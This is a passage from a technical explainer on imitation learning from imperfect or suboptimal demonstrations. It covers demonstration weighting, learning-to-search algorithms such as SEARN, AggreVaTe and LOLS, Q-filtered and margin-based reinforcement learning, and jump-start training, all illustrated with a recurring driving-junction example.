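r·ℓ₊ + (1 − r)·ℓ₋ = r(ℓ₊ − ℓ₋) + ℓ₋.

Only the first term on the right depends on the score, so unscored decisions can help to estimate the second. The predicted scores then become weights in *adversarial imitation*, which trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the learner's decisions from the demonstrators'. The learner earns a reward for decisions that the discriminator can't tell apart from the demonstrators'. The learner has to act in the environment, but it doesn't need the task's own reward.

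Errors in the predicted scores carry over into the imitation step. A variant avoids this by mixing the learner's own decisions with the scored ones, weighting each scored decision by 1 − r so that together they represent the bad part of the collection. It then trains the learner until the mixture matches the whole collection, which can happen only if the learner's decisions match the optimal part. This variant learned more slowly but eventually performed better.

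In tests on simulated robots, a third of the decisions came from an optimal policy and the rest from two half-trained ones. With scores for a fifth of the decisions, both methods performed nearly as well as the optimal policy on most tasks. Ordinary adversarial imitation of the whole collection did far worse. Random noise in the scores did little damage in the one task where Wu and colleagues tried it, but their scores came from a classifier trained on the demonstrations, not from people. A scorer who shares B's belief would give the wrong exit 0.9 and the right one 0.1, and the learner would take the right exit only 7% of the time, less often than with no scores at all.

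### A small trusted set and a large doubtful one

A trainer who can't get scores may still have a few runs by someone reliable. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, train a discriminator d(s, a) to recognise decisions like the trusted ones. Labelling the whole doubtful set as bad would be wrong, because it contains good decisions too. If a share q of it is good, the loss on the bad part alone is the loss on the whole doubtful set minus q times the loss on good decisions, and the trusted set provides an estimate of the latter. The discriminator therefore minimises

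q · E_T[−log d] + E_D[−log(1 − d)] − q · E_T[−log(1 − d)],

where E_T and E_D are averages over the trusted and doubtful sets. The trainer has to guess q.

The discriminator also receives the probability that the current policy gives to the action. Without it, the discriminator might learn to recognise where a decision was made rather than whether it was good. If the trusted recordings show only the ends of runs, it could give low scores to good decisions near the start.

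Xu and colleagues then choose the policy that makes the discriminator's task hardest, which leads to these cloning weights:

- for a trusted decision, c − q/(d(1 − d)), where c is a constant that the trainer sets
- for a doubtful decision, 1/(1 − d).

They keep d between 0.1 and 0.9, so the weight of a doubtful decision lies between 1.1 and 10. At the red sign, a discriminator that gives the correct exit 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1 produces the same 9-to-1 ratio as the scores did, and the learner again takes the correct exit 86% of the time. This is the highest ratio the limits on d allow, so if more than nine in ten doubtful visits to a state show the wrong action, that action still outweighs the correct one unless the trusted set covers the state.

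The method did well when the doubtful set was mostly bad runs. In one test on a simulated hopping robot, the trusted set was a single expert run, and the doubtful set mixed nine more expert runs with 1,000 runs of random actions. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 100, cloning the trusted run scored 24, cloning everything scored 2, and the weighted method scored 87. The weighted method beat five alternatives on 21 of 24 similar tasks, but came first on only about half of the 12 tasks in which the doubtful runs ranged from bad to good. A likely reason is that a discriminator trained to recognise the best runs is poor at weighting decent ones.

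A trusted set much smaller than the mixed-quality set tends to bias the discriminator's boundary and makes its weights unreliable, according to *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026).

### Several identified demonstrators and no scores

Often the only extra information is who made each recording. Beliaev and colleagues show that this can be enough to estimate how skilled each person is. Their method, ILEED, assumes that demonstrator i, choosing among K actions in state s, acts according to

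πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s))/K.

This is the earlier mixture of clean policy and noise, with uniform noise and a separate noise rate, 1 − ρᵢ(s), for each person and state. The skill ρᵢ(s) comes from comparing a list of numbers for the abilities the state requires with a list for the abilities the person has. The method fits the clean policy π*, the state requirements and the personal abilities together, to make all the recordings as probable as possible. A person who often acts differently from the others gets a low ρ, and their decisions have less influence on π*.

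The same data can fit a sharper clean policy with lower skill for every demonstrator, the ambiguity Sriraman and colleagues found for a single mentor. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can still recover the right policy if the demonstrators' mistakes follow the formula, the state requirements are already known, and those requirements overlap enough between states that skill in one constrains skill in another.

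On the robomimic recordings, ILEED raised success from 66% to 73% with the good pair's runs and from 39% to 47% with the weak pair's, but success stayed at 78% with the runs of all six operators. In a simulated task with three parts, each of three demonstrators had mastered one part and acted almost at random in the other two. The best of them scored 0.44 out of 1, while the policy ILEED learned from all their recordings scored 0.70 by combining their strengths. When all three demonstrators were good at every part, they scored 0.94 and ILEED's policy scored 0.89.

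ILEED assumes uniform noise, so it can be misled by mentor B. Suppose A and B each visit the red sign 40 times. A takes the right exit 38 times and the wrong one twice, and B always takes the wrong one. If the right exit is correct, the formula can't explain B's choices, because it assumes that even a driver with no skill picks the right exit half the time. Its best fit gives A a 5% error rate and treats B as guessing, so the recordings have probability 0.95³⁸ × 0.05² × 0.5⁴⁰. If the wrong exit is correct, B is a perfect driver and A is guessing, and the probability is 0.5⁴⁰, about 2,800 times as high. If ILEED is free to set skill separately at the red sign, it will conclude that B is the expert there. It would take about 1.4 visits by drivers like A to outweigh each visit by B.

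Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, drop the uniform noise. They assume that every demonstrator mixes the same good policy and the same bad policy in different proportions, and the bad policy can be anything. Their method trains a classifier to guess which demonstrator made a decision. Suppose driver 1 acts well 90% of the time, driver 2 acts well 10% of the time, and both supplied equally many decisions. If f is the probability that a decision is good, the classifier should attribute it to driver 1 with probability

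0.9f + 0.1(1 − f).

An answer of 0.9 therefore means f is 1, and an answer of 0.5 means f is 0.5. Since the drivers' skill is unknown, the method starts from random guesses. It then computes f for each decision, re-estimates each driver's skill as the share of their decisions with f above 0.5, and repeats these two steps. If the drivers end up with almost identical estimates, it starts again from new guesses.

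The recordings don't show which of the two policies is the good one, so Pan and colleagues ask an expert to check five decisions. In their tests, checking one decision worked about as well as checking five. The method relies heavily on the expert's judgment, so mentor B would be a poor choice for the role.

The scores then serve as a reward for a learner that acts in a simulator, and the method keeps correcting them as the learner produces new runs. In one test, six demonstrators ranged from 10% to 90% good decisions, and the method estimated their skill to within half a percentage point. On a simulated four-legged robot, the learner earned a reward of 6,085. The best baseline without quality labels earned 1,744, ILEED earned 1,428, and ordinary adversarial imitation trained on only the good decisions earned 5,660. These margins flatter the method because ILEED learned from recordings alone,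 with no simulator, and because the demonstrations were artificial mixtures of one good policy and one bad policy, exactly as the method assumes.

The method also needs a guess at the *expected expertise*, the share of good decisions in the setting where the scores will apply. When the demonstrators' shares of good decisions were spread between 10% and 90%, any guess from 0.3 to 0.8 sorted more than 99.9% of the decisions correctly. When all six demonstrators had between 5% and 15% good decisions, any guess of 0.4 or lower, including the true average of 0.1, labelled every decision as bad and left the learner with nothing to imitate. These labels were still 90% accurate, because 90% of the decisions were bad, so a trainer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. With a guess of 0.6, only 12% of the decisions the method selected were good, hardly better than picking at random.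 Only guesses close to 0.5 worked. The guess probably matters so much here because a decision's author gives little information about its quality when demonstrators have nearly the same skill.

A second setting is the share of decisions to imitate, and setting it too low is safer than setting it too high. In the same low-skill test, where 10% of the decisions were good, the reward was 5,888 when 5% of all decisions were selected, 5,932 at 10%, and 1,757 at 20%.

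### Outcomes of test runs

A demonstration can succeed and still be a bad example. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, describe people who picked up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. It worked for them, but a robot that copies this grip is likely to drop the spoon. Even experts can find it hard to spot such runs by watching them, so the researchers let the robot's own failures point to them. Their method, Demo-SCORE, works as follows:

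1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations and save several versions of it during training.
2. Let each version attempt the task, and record which attempts succeed.
3. For each version except the last, train a small classifier to predict from the robot's joint positions whether an attempt will succeed. Keep the classifier that predicts the last version's attempts best.
4. Average the classifier's predictions over each demonstration, and discard the demonstration if its average is no higher than the average over the attempts that trained the classifier.
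5. Train the policy again on what is left.

Testing the classifier on attempts by a different version keeps it from learning the quirks of one version. Fewer than 100 attempts in total can be enough. On simulated and real robot arms, the final policies had success rates 15 to 35 percentage points higher than policies trained on all the demonstrations. Robomimic's cloned policies had performed best when trained on all the demonstrations, but Chen and colleagues deliberately used collections in which some strategies were unreliable.

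All the demonstrations in their study had succeeded. In the junction task, discarding failed runs already removes every wrong exit, and leaves 36 of A's 100 runs and 36 of B's 100. About 23 of A's surviving runs pass the red sign, so the learner sees only the right exit there. If B is the only driver, no surviving run passes a red sign, so the learner doesn't learn what to do at one.

*Influence* methods ask how much each demonstration helps or hurts the trained policy. The direct test is to retrain without the demonstration and compare success rates, but this is hopeless for large collections. To see a one-point difference clearly at a success rate near 50%, a trainer would need about 20,000 test runs of each policy, for every demonstration. An approximation from statistics avoids the retraining. If a trainer gives demonstration z slightly more weight, the success rate changes in proportion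 to

−g · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z).

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the training loss on z, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, and H⁻¹∇ℓ(z) describes, apart from the sign, how extra weight on z would shift the policy's parameters. The vector g, estimated from test runs of the trained policy, is the direction in which shifting the parameters raises the success rate fastest. A negative result marks a demonstration that lowers the success rate. The approximation holds for small changes in weight, so it is less reliable for predicting the effect of removing a third of the collection at once. Demonstrations of situations that never came up in the test runs also appear to have little influence.

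### Consistent mistakes, rare cases and recoveries

Several weighting methods treat consistency as a sign of quality. *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations* (2022) describes one that assumes better demonstrations tend to be more consistent than noisy, worse ones. This assumption fits mentor A, who is less consistent than a careful driver, but not mentor B, who is perfectly consistent at the red sign. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) warns that when worse runs dominate the data, estimated confidence is likely to drift towards them.

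The same drift occurs with one of Xu and colleagues' baselines, which weights each decision by the probability that an earlier cloned policy gives it. At the red sign, the first policy takes the right exit 40% of the time. Weighting by its probabilities lowers that to 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 31%, and another round lowers it to 23%. The same procedure would help if the careful driver had made 60 of the visits. In Xu and colleagues' tests, where most of the data was bad, it usually did worse than cloning everything with equal weights.

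Methods that look for outliers or failures can also discard correct behaviour in difficult situations. Suppose half of all runs take place in fog, and a first policy finishes 90% of its clear runs and 40% of its foggy ones. A Demo-SCORE classifier whose input shows the fog would give a foggy demonstration an average score of about 0.64, below the threshold of about 0.80. Every foggy demonstration would be discarded, however well the driver drove, and the policy would be retrained without any examples of fog. A trainer can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each situation, if the recordings show which situation is which. It also helps to check how many demonstrations of each situation remain after filtering, before retraining.

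Recoveries can be lost for a similar reason. A driver who drifts off the line and steers back has made a mistake and then shown how to correct it. Deleting the whole run because of the mistake also deletes the correction, and getting such examples through DAgger's live questions takes a lot of effort. Scoring each decision separately can save the correction, but a discriminator trained on a few flawless runs may still reject it because those runs contain no recoveries. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) points out that weighting decisions by closeness to expert behaviour gives little weight to good decisions outside that behaviour and wastes much of the data. It proposes weighting a decision by how much better it is than what the learner would have done, which requires estimating each action's value.

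## Improving on a poor reference policy by testing alternatives

The most direct way to estimate an action's value is to take it and see how the run ends. Weighting demonstrations can only favour recorded decisions, so it can't teach a learner the right exit at the red sign if every recorded driver took the wrong one. A learner that can go back to the sign and try both exits can find the right one.

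Researchers in natural language processing developed this idea under the name *learning to search*. Labelling each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on is a series of decisions, like a drive past 20 junctions. A program can restart the series at any word for almost nothing and score the finished result against a correct answer. The method starts from a *reference policy*, an existing policy that may be poor. *Learning to Search for Dependencies* (2015) describes roughly these steps:

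1. Run some policy until it reaches a chosen state. This is the *roll-in*.
2. Return to that state several times and take a different action each time.
3. After each action, let some policy finish the run, and record the result. This is the *roll-out*.
4. Train the learner on how far each action fell short of the best one.

The roll-in and roll-out policies can be the reference, the learner or a mixture of the two. They can also use information that the learner won't have at test time, such as the correct answer, as *Non-Monotonic Sequential Text Generation* (2019) points out.

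### Why one tested change can't make things worse

Let V(s) be the value of state s under the reference, and let Q(s, a) be the expected reward from taking action a there and then following the reference to the end. The *performance difference lemma* relates the learner's performance to these values exactly:

J(learner) − J(reference) = Σ E[Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)],

where the sum runs over the H steps, and sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t when the learner is in control.

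The proof given by Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, uses the same handover idea as DAgger's bound. Let Jₜ be the average reward when the learner makes the first t decisions and the reference makes the rest. Then J_H is the learner's performance, J₀ is the reference's, and

J(learner) − J(reference) = (J₁ − J₀) + (J₂ − J₁) + … + (J_H − J_(H−1)).

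The learner makes the first t − 1 decisions in both Jₜ and Jₜ₋₁, so the distribution of states at step t is the same. The learner then makes decision t in Jₜ, while the reference makes it in Jₜ₋₁, and the reference makes all later decisions in both. The difference Jₜ − Jₜ₋₁ is therefore the average of Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ), and summing these differences over t gives the lemma.

In *one-step improvement*, the learner always takes the action with the highest Q. V(s) is an average of Q(s, a) over the actions the reference might take, so it can't exceed the highest Q. Every term in the sum is therefore zero or more, and the learner does at least as well as the reference, however poor the reference is.

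With mentor B as the reference, the wrong exit at the red sign is worth 0 and the right one is worth 1, because B drives perfectly from junction 8 onwards. The learner therefore switches to the right exit, which gains 1 in the 64% of runs with a red sign and raises the completion rate from 36% to 100%. With mentor A as the reference, the right exit at junction 1 is worth 0.95^19 = 0.38 and the wrong one is worth 0. The right exit is also worth more at every later junction, and the gains from all 20 junctions again add up to 0.64. Testing outcomes therefore corrects both random and systematic mistakes.

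Testing alternatives can't always correct two mistakes that depend on each other. Suppose driver C takes the wrong exit at both junction 7 and junction 8 whenever the sign is red. Both exits at junction 7 are then worth 0, because C would fail at junction 8 anyway. The learner has no reason to change its choice at junction 7 until it has learned what to do at junction 8.

The lemma also assumes exact values, but a trainer can only estimate them from trial runs. At junction 1, A finishes 38% of the runs that start with the right exit, so ten trials of that exit have a 99% chance of including at least one finish. Telling apart actions whose values are close takes many more trials.

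### SEARN and AggreVaTe

SEARN, which Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009) introduced in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, starts from a policy that uses the correct answers in the training data. Given a partly labelled sentence, this policy picks the next label that leads to the best result. It can't be used on new sentences because their correct labels are unknown, so the learner has to replace it gradually.

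In each round, SEARN runs the current policy, tries every action at each state along the way, and follows the current policy to the end after each action. It trains a classifier on the resulting costs. The new policy uses this classifier for each decision with a small probability β and the old policy otherwise. After enough rounds, SEARN discards what remains of the starting policy.

The steps must be small because each cost is calculated as if only one decision changes. If β is small enough, the new classifier rarely makes more than one decision in a run. The theorem uses β = 1/H³ and 2H³ · ln H rounds, which is about 48,000 for a run of 20 decisions. Daumé and colleagues call these settings pessimistic and in practice choose β on held-out data.

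The theorem guarantees that the final loss is at most the starting policy's loss plus a term for the classifiers' errors and a term that shrinks as runs get longer. This is a good guarantee when the starting policy is nearly perfect, but it allows the learner to be poor if the starting policy is poor.

AggreVaTe, Ross and Bagnell's extension of DAgger, lets the learner act up to a random step and try an action, then has the reference finish the run. It records the cost of the rest of the run, pools these records from all rounds, and trains the learner to choose low-cost actions. After enough rounds, the learner's loss relative to the reference is at most Hε, where ε is the average shortfall, measured by the reference's values, of the best single policy the learner can represent. If the learner can represent the rule "take the action with the highest Q", ε is zero and the learner achieves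 one-step improvement.

Ross and Bagnell use the example of driving near a cliff to explain why training on costs is better than training on agreement with the reference. Once the learner drives off the cliff, the reference is very easy to imitate because it only goes straight. A method that counts disagreements might therefore learn to drive off. However, each AggreVaTe run yields one record, while DAgger gets an answer for every state the learner visits. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and then refining the result with AggreVaTe.

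A learner can also go wrong because it is less skilled than its reference. Suppose a narrow road beside a cliff is worth 1 to the reference and a longer, safer road is worth 0.9. If the learner falls off the narrow road nine times out of ten, that road is worth only 0.1 to the learner. The narrow road still scores higher in the reference's roll-outs, so the learner takes it and usually falls. Ross and Bagnell also describe the reverse variant, in which the reference rolls in and the learner rolls out. Its guarantee is useful only if the reference visits nearly the same states as the good policy the learner is meant to match.

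### LOLS: competing with the reference and with itself

Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, asked whether learning to search is useless when the reference is poor. Their algorithm, LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), processes each training example as follows:

1. Roll in with the current learner to each of the H steps in turn.
2. At each step, try every action.
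3. For each action, choose the reference with probability β and the learner otherwise, and let the chosen policy finish the run.
4. Update the learner on the H sets of costs.

The final policy is one of the learner's successive versions, picked at random, though in practice keeping the latest version is enough.

Rolling in with the reference can fail even if the reference is perfect. Suppose the reference always takes the main road but could also handle the back road, which has one tricky junction. Roll-outs with the reference show that both roads are equally good, but roll-ins with it never reach the tricky junction. The learner can therefore choose the back road without any training penalty and then has to guess at a junction it never trained on.

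Rolling out with an imperfect reference hides improvements. Chang and colleagues prove this with an example similar to the following. A left road and a right road lead to two junctions that look identical to the learner but not to the reference.

- At the end of the left road, north pays 0.5 and south pays 0.4. The reference goes north.
- At the end of the right road, north pays 1 and south pays 0.4. The reference mistakenly goes south.

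In the reference's roll-outs, the left road earns 0.5 and the right road 0.4, so the learner goes left and learns to turn north. It would double its reward by switching to the right road, because it would turn north there too. Roll-outs with the learner's own policy would reveal this, unlike the reference's. But using only the learner for both roll-in and roll-out ignores the reference, leaving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which is generally much harder.

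The mixture in step 3 gives LOLS a guarantee that covers both comparisons. Chang and colleagues state their Theorem 3 in terms of losses. In terms of rewards it is

β · [J(reference) − J(learner)] + (1 − β) · Σ [Dₜ − J(learner)] ≤ H · δ.

Here Dₜ is the best average reward the learner could get by changing its rule at step t alone, and δ is the average error per decision remaining after training. The terms in the sum are never negative. If they are all zero, the learner is *locally optimal*, meaning that no change to its rule at a single step improves it.

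Suppose β is 0.5 and H · δ is 0.01. If the learner performs exactly as well as the reference, the possible gains from single changes add up to at most 0.02. If its completion rate is 40 percentage points higher than the reference's, that limit rises to 0.42. The theorem then no longer shows that the learner is locally optimal, but the learner is already much better than the reference.

δ need not shrink to zero, even with unlimited data and a very flexible learner. The theorem compares the learner with the best action by the reference's values and the best action by its own values, and one choice can't always match both.

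Reaching a local optimum can also take a very long time. Consider tasks with H steps and two actions per step, where the action depends only on the step number. A policy is then a string of H zeros and ones, and neighbouring policies differ in one digit. Chang and colleagues assign losses so that an algorithm that always moves to the best neighbouring policy has to follow a long path. With three steps, the path is 000, 001, 011, 111, 110. The number of updates grows in proportion to 2^H, even if the algorithm knows every policy's exact loss. The losses are contrived, and the construction doesn't work when the loss is just the number of wrong decisions, but it rules out a general guarantee of reaching a local optimum quickly from an arbitrary starting policy.

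### The parsing experiment

Chang and colleagues tested these choices on dependency parsing, the task of identifying which word, called the parent, each word in a sentence depends on. The score is the percentage of words attached to the correct parent. They used an optimal reference, a suboptimal one that chose well only when the choice was obvious, and a bad one that took any legal action. LOLS used β = 0.5. The middle three columns show results when the learner rolled in.

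| Reference | Roll-out with reference | Roll-out with mixture (LOLS) | Roll-out with learner | SEARN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 84.0 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 81.1 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 | 63.4 |

When the reference went from optimal to bad, mixture roll-outs lost only about one point, while reference roll-outs lost 15. Rolling in with the bad reference gave scores between 65 and 69, whichever policy was used for roll-out.

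The learner roll-out column also gives a rough idea of the noise. The reference plays no part when the learner does both the roll-in and the roll-out, so those three scores should be equal, but they differ by 0.7 points. The 0.2-point gap between the first two scores in the top row therefore means little. With a bad reference, the mixture's lead of about two points over learner roll-outs is probably real, but it is much smaller than the gain from avoiding the reference's roll-outs.

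The mixture isn't always the best choice. When Chang and colleagues labelled parts of speech with an optimal reference, accuracy was 95.6% with reference roll-outs and 94.1% with the mixture. A reference's quality hardly matters in that task because the score counts each wrong label separately. Any fixed policy makes the same later mistakes whichever label is tested, so those mistakes cancel when the labels are compared.

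Some systems get only one try per case. A website, for example, can't test a page layout five times on the same visitor and compare the reactions. For these systems, Chang and colleagues describe a version that usually follows the learner but occasionally explores by changing one random decision to a random action and finishing with the mixture. With K possible actions, it multiplies the observed loss by K, since it tries each action only one time in K. The proven bound on the extra loss shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the bound takes eight times as many cases.

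### Looking more than one step ahead

The simplest remedy for driver C's double mistake is to test two decisions together. From junction 7, taking the right exit twice and then following C finishes the run. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) develops this idea into a method called THOR, which searches for the policy that maximises the reward over the next k steps plus an estimate of the reference's value at the state it reaches. With k = 1 this is AggreVaTe, and with no limit on k it is ordinary reinforcement learning.

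Suppose the estimate is within ε of the best possible policy's value in every state, and rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step. One-step improvement can fall short of the best policy by an amount of order εγ/(1 − γ). With k steps, the shortfall is at most of order εγ^k/(1 − γ^k). If γ is 0.99, the multiplier on ε is 99 for one step, about 9.5 for ten steps and about 0.6 for a hundred. A poor reference has a large ε, so it needs a longer search, which is harder because the number of possible action sequences multiplies with each step. Sun and colleagues report that, on simulated control tasks, THOR learned significantly better policies than AggreVaTe from imperfect value estimates.

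One-step improvement can be repeated, with each new policy serving as the next reference. Driver C's policy improves at junction 8 in the first round and at junction 7 in the second, provided that training visits junction 8. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) shows that, when learning from recordings, a series of small steps, each starting from the latest policy, can reach policies that no single step can.

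The benefit of looking ahead also holds when the learner can change its behaviour only in some states. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* that planning across all of those states, using the current policy's values once a run leaves them, does at least as well as choosing the best single step. These results also assume exact values.

With several references, the learner can use f(s), the highest of their values in state s, and choose the action that maximizes expected reward plus f at the next state. If reference k has the highest value in s, copying k's action already achieves at least f(s), so the learner's best action does too. The expected sum of the reward so far and f at the current state therefore never falls during the run, and the learner does at least as well as the best reference would from the same starting state. For example, if one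 driver fails only in fog and another only in rain, the learner can finish the drive in either condition.

### A recent test on video games

Roll-outs can improve a weak model even when the model is its own reference policy. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Move?*, trained models of 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters to play video games from screenshots. They collected 1,024 positions from a single game, the sliding-tile puzzle 2048. From each position they tried all four moves, followed each move with four short runs by the untrained model, and averaged the gains in score. That makes about 16,000 runs of at most ten decisions.

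In one position, moving left and moving right each gained 24 points immediately. After ten decisions, the average gain was 67 points for left and 144 for right, and this difference became the training signal.

The trained models then played 170 tasks across 34 games. Average progress towards the goal rose from 13.3% to 36.9% for the smallest model, from 11.3% to 40.5% for the middle one and from 28.8% to 41.8% for the largest. The ablations in the paper's main text vary the training algorithm, the source game and the way of collecting positions, but none trains on immediate score gains alone, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the roll-outs. Some of it may have come from general habits, such as not repeating a move that does nothing. That would help explain why training on a puzzle game raised the middle model's progress in running games from 8% to 50%.

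The untrained model also did the roll-ins, so the positions might not include those a better player reaches. To address this, Yang and colleagues had the model summarise its early games into written advice and play with that advice while collecting positions. The share of positions with a score of at least 500 rose from 1.3% to 19.4%. The smallest model's progress rose from 33.0% to 36.9% with one training algorithm and did not change with another.

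Stopping the roll-outs after ten decisions also weakens the theoretical guarantee. *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (2024) proves that complete roll-outs of a simple text-generating rule never produce a less probable text than the rule itself. It notes that shortened roll-outs lack this guarantee, though the known cases where they do worse than the rule are artificial. Yang and colleagues say they have not yet tested their method on long-horizon decisions. The method also needs a score read from inside the game and the ability to restore a saved position exactly, neither of which is available to a car on a real road.

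## Overriding demonstrated actions with the learner's own value estimates

A learner that can't return to a saved position can still estimate values from the runs it has, if it sees the rewards. It stores its own decisions alongside the demonstrator's and fits a function Q(s, a), called the *critic*, that estimates the value of taking action a in state s. The training target for each stored decision is the reward at that step plus the critic's estimate for the next state, so a reward at the end of a run gradually raises the estimates for earlier decisions. If the critic's estimate is higher for another action than for the demonstrated one, the learner can stop copying the demonstrator in that state.

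This can correct mentor B at the red sign, but only if some stored run took the right exit. The learner therefore has to try actions that the demonstrator did not take, and it needs a rule for when to believe the results.

### Copying only the actions that look better

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks, using 100 demonstrations that a person recorded in virtual reality. They combined reinforcement learning with a cloning loss that counts a demonstration only if the critic prefers it to the learner's own choice:

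loss = Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² · 1[Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))].

Here aᵢ is the demonstrated action in state sᵢ, π(sᵢ) is the learner's action, and the last factor is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. This condition is the *Q-filter*. Without it, the cloning loss would keep training the learner to copy the demonstrator's mistakes even after it had found better actions.

With three blocks and a reward only when all were in place, the method succeeded 99% of the time, cloning succeeded 1% of the time, and reinforcement learning without demonstrations never succeeded. The filter accounts for only part of this success. Removing the cloning loss made learning about half as fast with three blocks and prevented any success on longer tasks. Removing only the filter slowed learning with three blocks and gave mixed results with more. Nair and colleagues had already rejected more than half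 of their demonstrations because the tower fell, which may have left fewer bad actions for the filter to exclude.

They also tried cloning first and then continuing with reinforcement learning, but this did no better than cloning alone. The new critic's estimates were arbitrary, and training on them destroyed the cloned policy almost immediately.

The filter's yes-or-no decision causes trouble too. According to *SCAPE* (2021), it tends to make training oscillate, which can stop the policy from settling. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), every variant with a Q-filter did worse than gradually reducing the weight on demonstrations, possibly because the critic's early errors switched off good guidance. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a tolerance ε, so that the learner drops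 a demonstration only when its own action looks clearly better. The condition becomes

Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s)) − ε · |Q(s, π(s))|.

If ε is 0.1 and the critic gives the learner's action 0.65, a demonstrated action rated 0.60 still counts, because the threshold is 0.585.

### Margins and weights

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, trained a program to play Atari games from rewards and between three and twelve recorded games by a person. Their method, DQfD, first trains on the recordings alone. The recordings contain nothing about actions the person never took, so the critic's estimates for those actions are arbitrary. A training target that uses the highest estimate in the next state will pick up the largest of these arbitrary numbers and pass it back to earlier decisions. To prevent this, Hester and colleagues add a *margin loss*,

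maxₐ [Q(s, a) + l(a)] − Q(s, a_E),

where a_E is the demonstrated action and l(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The loss is zero only when the demonstrated action leads every alternative by at least 0.8. It pushes down just the strongest rival at each update, so *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes a stricter version for large action sets that pushes down every action inside the margin.

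DQfD keeps applying this loss to the recordings after the learner starts to play, which makes a demonstrator's mistakes hard to correct. At the red sign, the right exit is worth 1 and B's exit is worth 0, but the margin loss pushes the learner to value B's exit at least 0.8 above the right one. If the squared errors in the two values and the margin loss all count equally, the total loss is lowest when both exits are valued at 0.5. With any more weight on the margin loss, the learner takes B's exit.

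Nair and colleagues object that such a loss can make it impossible to improve on the demonstrator. It didn't always prevent improvement in the Atari experiments, where DQfD outscored the person's best demonstration in 14 of 42 games. The gain in learning speed was more consistent. Over the first million steps, DQfD did better than a similar algorithm without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games, and the other algorithm took 83 million steps on average to catch up.

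*Advantage-weighted cloning* replaces the all-or-nothing choice with a weight. The *advantage* of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than the average choice in that state. The new policy is

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(A(s, a)/β),

where π_ref is the policy behind the recordings and β is a positive number that the trainer chooses. The learner can reach this policy through the weighted cloning loss used for demonstrations of mixed quality, with w(s, a) = exp(A(s, a)/β). It is also the policy that earns the most reward after paying a penalty, in proportion to β, for moving away from the recordings.

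In the earlier example, 40 of 100 visits to the red sign showed the correct exit and 60 the wrong one. The correct exit has an advantage of 0.6 and the wrong one −0.4. The learner takes the correct exit 64% of the time with β at 1 and 97% with β at 0.25.

### Sharing control of a run

A demonstrator can also help by getting the learner to places it wouldn't reach alone. A learner that picks exits at random finishes the 20 junctions about once in a million runs, so it almost never sees a reward. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, let an existing policy, the guide, take the first h steps of each run and the learner take the rest. They start with h close to the full horizon and reduce it each time the two policies' combined performance reaches a threshold.

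When mentor A guides the first 19 junctions, 38% of runs reach junction 20, and the learner soon finds the right exit there. The learner then takes over from junction 19, and so on back to the start. The threshold must allow for the guide's errors, since even a perfect learner would finish only 38% of runs at the first stage.

The learner never has to copy the guide. Uchendu and colleagues prove that simple random exploration needs exponentially many samples in the horizon on some tasks, and that a good enough guide makes the number polynomial. The guide has to visit the states that the best policy visits, but it can choose badly in them. Mentor B would be good enough, because B's runs with a green sign take the learner past junction 7, and once the learner takes over at junction 7, it can try both exits at the red sign. But if a driver always went wrong at junction 7, whatever the sign,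 no guided run would reach junction 8. The learner would then need 14 correct random choices in a row to see a reward, which happens about once in 16,000 runs.

Uchendu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that had to grasp a specified object. Starting with 20 demonstrations, the method reached a 54% success rate, against 44% for the strongest alternative and 5% for cloning. With 20,000 demonstrations, the method and that alternative both reached 55%. Choosing the handover point at random worked nearly as well as moving it back step by step, so most of the benefit probably came from the states the guide reached.

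Handing over late also changes where the learner's part of the run begins. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that this is a serious problem for algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from their latest runs.

In the opposite arrangement, the learner drives and a person takes over when something looks wrong. RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) gives the learner a reward of −1 when the person takes over and 0 otherwise, so it learns to avoid situations that lead to takeovers. The learner doesn't have to copy what the person does next, which helps if a mentor is good at noticing trouble but clumsy at fixing it. But the method has no other reward to check the mentor against. If B took over whenever the learner headed for the correct exit at the red sign, the learner would come to prefer the wrong one.

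### Why the best-looking alternative disappoints

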